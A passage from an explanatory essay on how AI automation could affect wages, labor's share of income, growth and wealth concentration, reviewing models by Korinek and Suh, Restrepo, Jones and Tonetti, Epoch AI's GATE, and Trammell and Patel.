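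The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor also need not be above 1. Trammell and Korinek judge that the two are still complements today, or at most on the boundary, so the calculation above applies only if AI raises the elasticity above 1.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024) model this change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, one of the benchmarks with which Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario for 2030. Work in the model consists of many small tasks, which are gross complements and differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines become able to do tasks that need more compute. People can also do the tasks that machines can do, and only people can do the rest.

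Automating one more task affects wages in two ways. It raises output, because machines are cheaper than people at that task, and this pushes wages up. It also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is larger at the start and the second is larger later, so with a fixed amount of capital, wages rise and then fall. Investment raises them again, because more machines make the output of automated tasks plentiful, which makes the work that only people can do more valuable.

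Labor stops being scarce at a definite point, when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches

K ÷ (K + L).

Korinek and Suh measure capital so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is reached when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent. Beyond it, too few tasks require people to employ every worker, so some have to return to tasks that machines can do. Their wage there equals the return on one unit of capital, and because workers can change tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level.

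Wages can drop abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, tasks are strong complements and capital stays at ten units per worker. Wages climb, giving workers little reason for alarm, until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. As the share of tasks machines can do rises from 83 to 91 percent, output rises by 28 percent, wages fall by 85 percent and, by their formula, the labor share falls from 78 to 9 percent.

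If investment always caught up immediately, wages would rise each time machines took over a task, until the last one. Wages would then fall to what a machine earns, and Korinek and Suh prove that no pattern of saving can prevent this.

If some tasks are never automated, what happens to wages depends on the speed of automation. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas to the parameters of their simulations. They assume that households save 56 percent of output, which is implausibly high, so the speeds are only illustrative.

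| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a collapse | 0% |

In the first two rows, investment easily keeps up with automation, wages grow as fast as output, and the labor share stays stable. In the last row, automation outpaces investment and labor permanently stops being scarce. The 12 and 15 percent rows are the most interesting for comparing the two measures, because wages rise forever while the labor share falls toward zero, even though tasks are complements. Korinek and Suh (2024) state that the labor share converges to one in this case, but this must be a slip, since wages grow more slowly than output in their own formulas.

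With these model parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run when automation proceeds at a steady 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. That is also the pace at which the long-run labor share reaches zero. A government that steered automation purely to maximize wage growth would therefore let labor's share slowly fall to zero. To keep the share positive in the long run, it would have to accept slower wage growth.

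The stable share in the first two rows may not be permanent either. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines that do all work can be built, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, because higher pay for the last human tasks increases the gain from automating them.

### Wages after full automation

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages grow at about the pace of the past century. Two others reach AGI in 20 years and in 5 years, the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In the 20-year case, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. In both cases, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

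The fourth path combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that machines can't do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse early, but capital keeps accumulating. Around the ninth year, labor becomes scarce again and wages start to recover. Someone who saw only the first few years could not tell this path from a permanent collapse.

The same labor share can occur with much higher or much lower wages. Under Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage after full automation is about 36 percent of its starting level. It then stays constant while output grows, so the labor share keeps falling and reaches 0.6 percent when output is 39 times its original level. In the earlier economy with an elasticity of 2, the labor share is also 0.6 percent once output has grown 10,000-fold, but wages are 100 times their starting level.

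The size of the wage cut is less reliable than its direction. Trammell and Korinek show that production functions that fit today's data equally well can imply quite different wages after full automation, because nobody can yet observe how much a worker would produce next to a machine that does the same job. Korinek and Suh also hold all other technology constant in these simulations. When they let AI automate research as well, technical progress accelerates so much that wages start rising again after the collapse, while labor's share continues to shrink. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, wages instead settle at a ceiling.

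Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. Even on the slow path, where wages would otherwise rise forever, they now peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Each extra machine adds less to output because it has fewer resources to work with, so investment and growth eventually stop while automation continues. The labor share then settles at a small positive level, although wages have collapsed.

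Trammell and Korinek's version is milder. They put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent today and assume that capital keeps improving. With a resource share of 5 percent and an elasticity of 2, their formula implies that wages rise 8.9-fold when output grows 100-fold, instead of tenfold. Wages still rise as long as the elasticity is below 20. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, wages fall by about a fifth. The effect of scarce land on the cost of living is a separate problem.

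Better robots can also lower pay by attracting investment away from the tools that people use. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with two sectors, one run by robots alone and one where people work with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital into the first sector until both sectors earn the same return, leaving each worker with less equipment. Suppose equipment receives a third of income in the second sector. If robots become twice as efficient and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 29 percent. To keep wages from falling, workers' own productivity has to grow at least half as fast as the robots' efficiency.

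All these figures are for the average worker. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, people differ in the most complex task they can do. Those whose skills machines have matched earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead, while those who can still do tasks that machines can't may earn more and more. If automation keeps advancing without overtaking everyone, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while the pay of nearly everyone else collapses.

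Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as the priests, judges and lawmakers that Korinek and Suh suggest. Enough such jobs would keep labor scarce even when machines could do them. In their simulation of a 20-year path to AGI, a government that wants to maximize wage growth starts holding automation back in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced.

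### Will growth explode?

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to simulate the whole process. In the model, spending on AI buys compute and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. That raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. For growth to pass 30 percent a year, AI must automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. When they assumed that AI developers and investors were more cautious and that displaced workers never found other tasks to do, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

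GATE doesn't calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so its growth figures are compatible with any of the wage paths above. Some of its results are hard to believe. The default settings imply growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, and an ideal investment in AI of 25 trillion dollars in 2025, about half of what the world's workers earn in a year. Potlogea and Ho are not sure whether investors have missed an extraordinary opportunity or the model omits something investors know about. They conclude that people should not be confident either that explosive growth will come or that it can't.

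Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) makes the most developed case for slow acceleration. (Charles Jones is also one of the economists behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios.) Jones and Tonetti call tasks weak links because one weak task limits output however much the others improve. If a company can write unlimited software but still needs people to negotiate contracts, it can sell only as much as the negotiators can handle.

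Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most past growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity growth in the American private sector up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to determine which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they describe as heroic.

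They then project this process forward, with automation and the discovery of new ideas speeding each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are fragile; *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier draft, in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

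A simple calculation shows what weak links can and can't rule out. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts, and displaced workers move to the tasks that are left. If machines can do a fraction m of tasks, output is at most

1 ÷ (1 − m)²

times what it was without them. Automating 30 percent of tasks therefore no more than doubles output, and a hundredfold increase requires 90 percent. Weak links put a limit on output at each stage of automation, but how fast the economy grows depends on how quickly it gets from one stage to the next.

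The main dispute is over that speed. GATE also includes bottlenecks, and its elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, though Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value. The models differ more in how they set the pace of automation. GATE derives it from the growth of compute, while Jones and Tonetti derive it from the record since 1950. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Growth in that scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, whereas the blogger expects at least 30 percent.

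Most economists are closer to Jones and Tonetti. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that closed in February 2026, they gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that even in that scenario, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they forecast American growth of only 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. In the same scenario, they expected the proportion of adults in the labor force to fall from about 63 percent to 55 percent by 2050.

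If AI is better than people at most tasks, a forecast of 3.5 percent requires weak links to hold back growth very strongly or adoption to be very slow. The record since 1950 can't establish either condition, because no earlier machine came close to doing most tasks. GATE's unrealistic investment figures are an equally good reason to doubt its timetable. Potlogea and Ho's moderate position is the most defensible.

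The dispute also matters for the labor share, because as long as people do the scarcest tasks, the bottleneck that slows growth also supports their pay. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. If he is right, workers' share of income is safer while growth stays ordinary, and explosive growth would be a sign that their share was about to fall.

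### Owners, transfers and strikes

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. A collapse in wages doesn't make this household poorer, because its income from machines rises by more than its wages fall. GATE also has only one kind of household. Neither model can therefore show who would receive the income that doesn't go to wages, or what would happen to people who own nothing but their labor.

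Such people would need transfers, and the cost depends mostly on growth. In Korinek and Suh's economy, restoring their original pay would take about 28 percent of output if output had grown by half, but only 1 percent if it had grown 39-fold. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues more generally that labor's share reveals little about the effects of AI unless one also knows how fast the economy grows. But as in the scenarios for 2030, workers would also need some way to make owners pay.

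Workers' power to reduce output by striking varies widely between economies with the same labor share. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and a labor share of 6 percent, output would fall by about 12 percent if every worker walked out permanently. At 30 percent annual growth, the economy would make up that loss in less than six months. After full automation in Korinek and Suh's model, a walkout by every worker would reduce output only by the labor share, which is 0.6 percent by the time output has grown 39-fold.

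Where automation is fast but never complete, as in the 12 and 15 percent rows of the table, the labor share also approaches zero. But production would stop if everyone walked out, because machines can't do the remaining tasks at any price. Jones warns that damage to a single weak link can do great harm, and he has in mind attackers who use AI to hack the financial system. Workers who refused to do the last human tasks could cause the same kind of disruption if they could organize. Owners would then have another reason to automate those tasks.

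## Restrepo's AGI economy: decent wages for work nobody would miss

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo argues that after full automation workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, although their share of income would fall toward zero and the economy would hardly need them. This outcome falls between those of models in which wages multiply and models in which they collapse. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, wrote the paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI.

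### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo describes the economy as a long list of kinds of work. He defines AGI as the ability of computers to do all of them with a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be too large to be worth using. He includes even therapy, where a system that never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is always available could make up for the missing human touch with enough compute. For physical work, he counts the energy machines use as part of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

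Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't grow indefinitely unless people get ever more of it or pay an ever higher price for it. Restrepo's examples include food and energy production, logistics, science and national security. The rest is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of this work stays the same and its price doesn't rise without limit. He suggests hospitality, literature, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

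More work counts as a bottleneck than these examples suggest. Discussing the paper with Fradkin in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell proposes that work is supplementary when its elasticity of substitution is above 1. Restrepo's definition is stricter, because it counts any work whose price rises forever as a bottleneck. In the standard production function, wages keep rising with output at any finite elasticity above 1, so work is supplementary only if the elasticity is infinite.

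Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. As long as only people do it, its price keeps rising, while the cost of doing it with compute is finite and stops rising as compute becomes more plentiful. At some point automation is cheaper. Supplementary work may never become expensive enough to automate.

In Restrepo's model, people don't keep any bottleneck work to themselves, though Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage might suggest they would. The principle holds that two countries gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best, even if one is better at everything. Restrepo answers that if only people did some of the essential work, the economy would have a fixed amount of that work and ever more of the rest. Similarly, when one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their prices. People can still specialize, but machines do the same work alongside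 them.

### A wage set by the price of compute

A small example shows what happens to wages. Suppose an economy has only two tasks, keeping records and repairing equipment, and

output = 2 × √(records × repairs).

Record-keeping and repairs are both bottlenecks. There are 100 workers, and each can do one unit of either task. Before AI, 50 workers do each task, output is 100 and everyone earns 1. AI systems then learn both tasks. Replacing a worker takes one unit of compute in record-keeping and four in repairs.

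Once there are at least 400 units of compute, the economy uses some of it for both tasks, and each extra unit adds 0.5 to output. A worker who does repairs frees four units of compute for other uses, which is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. A worker who keeps records frees only one unit, so all the workers move to repairs. The formula for output becomes

output = 0.5 × (compute + 4 × workers).

Compute and labor now simply add up. Restrepo proves that this happens with any production function that has constant returns to scale, as long as all work is a bottleneck. (Supplementary work adds a separate term, which doesn't grow with compute.) In a competitive market,

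wage = value of one unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker.

The second term refers to the task that would take the most compute among those the worker can do. People who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than this formula implies, because otherwise replacing them with machines would be profitable.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labor share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
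|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3,600 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 39,600 | 20,000 | 2 | 1% | 0.5% |

The wage doubles only because people are relatively good at repairs. If AI could do repairs with one unit of compute too, a unit of compute would add 1 to output and the wage would be 1, as it was before AI. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about robots with the same skills as people. In the repairs example, better algorithms for the last hard task would make the economy richer but halve everyone's pay.

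The wage stays fixed in the table because no other technology improves. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and the stock of knowledge multiplies the output of both machines and workers. Under Restrepo's formulas, wages then grow at the same rate as knowledge. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), output grows by 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent, so the labor share still falls toward zero.

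### How much compute people are worth

Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power to show how small the labor share could become. He assumes a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for the world's population. He puts the capacity of all existing computers at 10²¹ operations a second and says it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. In his model, the labor share can't exceed people's share of the combined computing power of people and machines. If computers reached 10⁵⁴, that share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

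On the same figures, human brains still have far more computing power than AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in typical AI work, so the total was around 1.5 × 10²² operations a second. That total would have to grow between 500-fold and 500,000-fold to equal the computing power of all human brains. If it doubled every year, this would take 9 to 19 years, and people would then account for half of the combined computing power.

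These dates depend on the assumption that replacing a worker takes as much compute as a brain has. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of that compute and does arithmetic better than any person, so the labor share could fall much sooner. In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. Progress in chips has slowed, and if additional compute costs more than it earns, investors will stop adding it. The labor share would then stop falling and stay above zero.

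### The zone without AI

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages never fall below their level before AI. To prove it, he imagines that a small group of workers, say 1 percent, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, leaves for a zone without AI. With constant returns to scale, they can produce 1 percent of what the economy produced before AI. That equals 1 percent of the old total wages, because the old economy used only labor. In a competitive market, the economy they leave loses output equal to their wages, which are 1 percent of current total wages.

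A competitive economy already produces as much as it can with its resources, so the move can't increase total output. The group must therefore give up at least as much as it produces in the zone, which means current wages are at least as high as the old ones. Nobody has to leave for the proof to work. But it covers only the sum of all wages, so workers with a particular skill can still lose.

The proof also requires that the people in the zone need only their own labor. Real workers need land, energy and materials, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if they must compete with AI for these. Andrey Fradkin calls the idea that people could simply recreate their old economy "ridiculous", and Benzell points out that a powerful AI might use up the wood before any settlers reached the forest. Benzell adds that AI could draw investment away from the tools people use, as in Trammell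 and Korinek's two-sector example.

Adding land to the example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that landowners always receive a tenth of income and that the amount of land is fixed. The wage is still higher after AI arrives, but it falls as machines multiply and returns to its old level when people and machines together do 1,024 times as much work as people used to do. By then, output and the rent on an acre are both 512 times as high as before AI. A worker who earns the same as before can rent only 1/512 as much land, and so cannot afford land in the zone without AI. Further growth pushes the wage below its old level.

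Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labor. The second argument is true of people as a whole but not of tenants. In the example, total wages are 90 both before AI and when the wage returns to its old level, while rent rises from 10 to 5,120.

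Rents need not rise that much. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated goods become plentiful while something else, such as land, stays scarce. Rents rise if people soon have enough of the automated goods and spend less on them in total, because the money shifts to land, but fall if cheaper goods lead people to spend more on them. The paper also shows that a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting rent only if people keep using it to capacity. This is another risk for workers in Restrepo's economy, because people paid for saving compute would earn little if much of it sat idle.

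Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects scarce land and energy to push wages down eventually. He argues that technical progress may keep wages up for many years, but it has physical limits, and once it slows, each additional machine makes labor less valuable. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence because workers would starve and labor would become scarce. Machines that need less energy than a person could fill that shortage, so wages could stay below subsistence. Comparative advantage means people could still find some work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay for their food. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though he stresses that people could still live well on dividends or public support.

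Benzell, by contrast, gives about a 70 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Both sets of odds are guesses. The proof is valid for an economy that uses only compute and labor, but real economies also use land and energy. Whether wages hold up therefore depends on whether technology improves faster than land and energy become scarce.

### Who loses during the transition

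How workers fare during the transition to full automation depends on what limits automation. Restrepo first considers the case where AI systems can already do the work, but there isn't yet enough compute to use them everywhere. In the two-task example without land, compute first replaces people in record-keeping while the wage stays at 1. After that, more records make repairs more valuable, and the wage rises to 2. In an economy with many skills, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Pay for workers in those tasks falls temporarily as they move to other work, but total wages never fall.

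Alternatively, compute may be plentiful while firms wait for better algorithms. Suppose there are already 3,600 units of compute, but AI can only keep records. Repairs are extremely scarce, so the wage is 6 and output is 1,200. Once AI can also do repairs, output immediately jumps to 2,000, the wage drops by two thirds to 2, and the labor share falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. Restrepo's result still holds, because workers earned 1 before AI.

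On this path, workers' wages fall abruptly when AI learns the last task they could do, and even total wages can drop. People whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large premiums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, likens them to American construction workers on data center projects, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. The building boom can explain that premium without Restrepo's model, but if the model applies, the premium will end once robots can do the work.

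Thompson and colleagues consider the benefits to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does. They argue that his result compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today would start from partial automation. The drop from 6 to 2 shows why the starting point matters. They expect the real transition to combine the two paths, with a lack of compute delaying the automation of some tasks and a lack of algorithms delaying that of others.

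### If half the workforce stopped

Restrepo ends the paper with the claim in its title. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". He mainly means that people would lose a sense of purpose, because they would no longer feel that their work made society better off. His claim also implies that workers would lose bargaining power, even if nobody's pay fell.

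The last column of the table shows the size of that loss. Between the first row and the last, the wage doubles, but the output lost if half the workforce walked out falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. Even a walkout by every worker would reduce output only by the labor share, as in Korinek and Suh's model after full automation. The change can happen suddenly. With 3,600 units of compute, a walkout by every worker would stop all production the day before AI learned to do repairs, but would reduce output by only 10 percent the day after.

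Striking against a single employer wouldn't work any better. A worker who leaves takes away 2 units of output, twice as much as before AI. But the employer can replace that output at no loss by renting four units of compute for 2, and if the worker demands more than 2, compute is cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that unions will lose leverage for this reason. After AGI, no group of workers would be indispensable as Marshall's plasterers were. People in supplementary work might have slightly more room to bargain. A waiter who earns 1.5 and would cost 2 to replace could hold out for a raise of up to a third, unless customers preferred to do without waiters.

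Wages in this economy therefore depend on competition among employers, not on workers' ability to withhold labor. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers are paid less than they add to output. A strike would do little to stop this. Transfers would eventually be cheap, as in Korinek and Suh's economy. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, but his model includes no reason for the owners of compute to agree.

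Some critics deny that machines could replace people in all work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, since fans want to watch humans struggle. Benzell mentions the Jewish tradition that requires parents to pay a member of the priestly family five silver coins for a firstborn son. Such work could keep the labor share slightly above zero, and Benzell thinks the share is unlikely to fall below 1 percent within a century of AGI. But this work wouldn't give people much leverage over the rest of the economy. Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow without limit even if AI never learns some tasks, provided that the value of those tasks stays bounded.

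Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, replying directly to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed". They argue that as AI gets cheaper, people's capacity to check its work becomes the scarce resource. Without that checking, the economy fills up with output that scores well on every measure but isn't what anyone wanted. Using AI to check AI doesn't solve the problem, they say, because both may miss the same errors. If they are right, checking is a bottleneck task that machines can't take over, and Restrepo's formula for output never applies.

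However, Restrepo would be wrong in the long run only if AI remained unable to do this checking at any cost, and shared blind spots in today's systems don't establish that. Catalini and colleagues also describe how human checkers could lose their position. Automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge such work, while experts' knowledge becomes training data for their replacements. Companies can also profit from using AI without checking it, because much of the harm falls on others. The public might miss the checkers after something went wrong, but a strike works by putting pressure on employers, who by this account would often be willing to do without checkers.

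## Trammell and Patel: who owns the economy after full automation

When almost no income goes to workers, almost all of it goes to the owners of the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote about growth under transformative AI with Korinek, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced labor, or to their heirs. They define full automation as the state of an economy that has abundant capital and can automate the production of every product or a close substitute for it, and they don't predict when it will arrive. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages.

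### Why fortunes would grow apart

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, saving by the rich lowers returns and raises wages, which partly offsets the concentration of wealth. Another hammer adds little without an extra worker to use it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States.

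After full automation, machines would stay useful as their numbers grew, so this correction would disappear. A family's future income would depend on what it owned at the start, how much it saved and what return it earned. Large investors have often earned higher returns. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the biggest American university endowments got the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Small investors can also rarely buy into private companies, which now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

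Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a milder forecast, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and today's gaps would become permanent. Trammell and Patel reply that people would still save different amounts, so the gaps would widen.

Unequal saving is a stronger part of their argument than unequal access to investments. According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were getting closer to selling shares to the public in October 2026. In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, Trammell himself guessed that it would become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy.

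### What Americans own

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but the report they had used went offline and they came to doubt the number.) For publicly traded shares it is about 0.9 or higher. The table shows their figures for who owned these shares in 2023. The last column divides each group's holdings by its size.

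| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of household-owned shares | Holdings relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares at all in 2022. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half of the assets of the poorer half of the country. Trammell and Patel doubt that homes would gain much from automation. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from an aging building and from being near other people.

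If everyone owned the same mixture of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages became a negligible part of income. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might reach 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate, because the rich own more of the assets that AI makes productive. The 0.95 figure is an illustration, but it is well above the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

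### One household with assets, one with a wage

Suppose an economy has two households that each start with an income of 100,000 dollars a year. One owns machines worth 500,000 dollars that return 20 percent a year. It spends half of this income and buys more machines with the other half, so its wealth grows by 10 percent a year. The other owns nothing and lives on wages, which rise by 3 percent a year after inflation. It spends everything it earns.

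| | Start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $100,000 | $243,000 | $589,000 |
| Income from machines | $100,000 | $1.7 million | $30 million |
| Labor share | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Human share | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Working household's part of consumer spending | 67% | 22% | 4% |
| Working household's part of investment | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The labor share falls toward zero, but the human share stays at 100 percent because people own all the machines. After 60 years, the working household can buy nearly six times as much as it could at the start. It does two thirds of the spending at first, so it has more influence than the owners over what shops sell. It loses that influence as the owners grow richer, and it never had any influence over investment. A higher wage would not give it any unless it used part of the wage to buy assets. If it saved a tenth of its wage from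 the first year and reinvested half of its returns, its machines would earn $429,000 a year after 30 years, well above its wage.

Trammell and Patel distinguish between a person's absolute budget and their place in the distribution. Someone who cares only about their budget may have little to fear. Someone who wants to keep their place would have to start accumulating early, save almost everything and take unusual risks, which would bankrupt most who tried.

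The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, would choose the budget, and would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging even if other people owned galaxies. By his account, Patel thinks it would be wrong for a few heirs to own galaxies even if everyone else had an income of 10 million dollars a year. But Zvi concedes that people have good reason to fear inequality, because great wealth soon becomes political power. His preference for the budget therefore depends on a political system that the very wealthy can't buy.

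The human share could also fall without any change in the law. Trammell and Patel expect charitable foundations, which nobody owns, to receive a growing part of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, so one that earned 20 percent could grow by 15 percent a year, faster than the wealth of the owners in the example. Its trustees would decide what to invest in, and its income would reach people only when the foundation spent it. Zvi finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider foundations but not AI systems, which might also come to own capital.

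### Would people still pay for human work?

Some critics deny that the labor share would fall so far. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that people will still prefer human-made content and human company, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*.

Trammell shows in his later essay for Forethought that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

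10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But prices reflect the value of one more unit, and that value collapses for whatever becomes plentiful. If L stays at 1, people spend 12 percent of their budget on human services when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

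Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because K would not remain a fixed set of goods. The Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of its original drink, yet the drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as rivals invented new drinks. Human services also take up the customer's time, and people would give up more to spend an evening at a concert as machine-made entertainment improved. And some rich people want capital for its own sake. Two billionaires competing to own the most machines could in principle push the labor share to zero by themselves.

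The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, is more hopeful about human services. He told Patel about one of his experiments, in which people paid much more for an art print by a person than for one by AI when only one copy existed. With 500 copies, the human print's price fell a lot and the AI print's price did not change. People seem to value a connection with the artist that is hard to sell on a large scale. In a written exchange with Imas, Trammell rejected the idea that billionaires' spending today shows what everyone will buy once they are rich. He compared this to predicting a modern American's budget from that of a wealthy person in medieval England.

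Imas acknowledges that nobody has the data to settle this. If Thompson is right, workers would keep a large share of income, but much of that income would depend on what owners enjoyed, and owners would still control investment.

### Can democracy survive without workers?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier after full automation if democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

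Others doubt that proviso. Acemoglu and Robinson linked the spread of democracy to the economic power that industry gave to workers who could organize, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has argued that people who lose such power could lose political power too. One possible remedy is to steer technology so that production always needs workers, but Trammell and Patel reject it because rising wages would keep increasing the reward for replacing workers.

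Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they are able to disrupt an economy, as well as because they are needed to run it. They expect advanced technology to spread the power to disrupt more widely, which they also consider a serious danger. They suggest that, with some imagination, a society could find safe ways to give everyone enough power to demand a say in its laws. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. People whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym instead of returning to manual labor.

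The comparison assumes that some institution will do for political power what gyms do for fitness, but Trammell and Patel don't describe one. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes that the ability to do harm threatens other people more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. It would also give governments a reason to treat their populations as a danger. Even if it worked, the power would belong to whoever was most willing to use it. A majority can strike or vote for a particular policy, but the ability to do harm doesn't help it agree on a policy or carry one out.

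### Who would pay a tax on capital?

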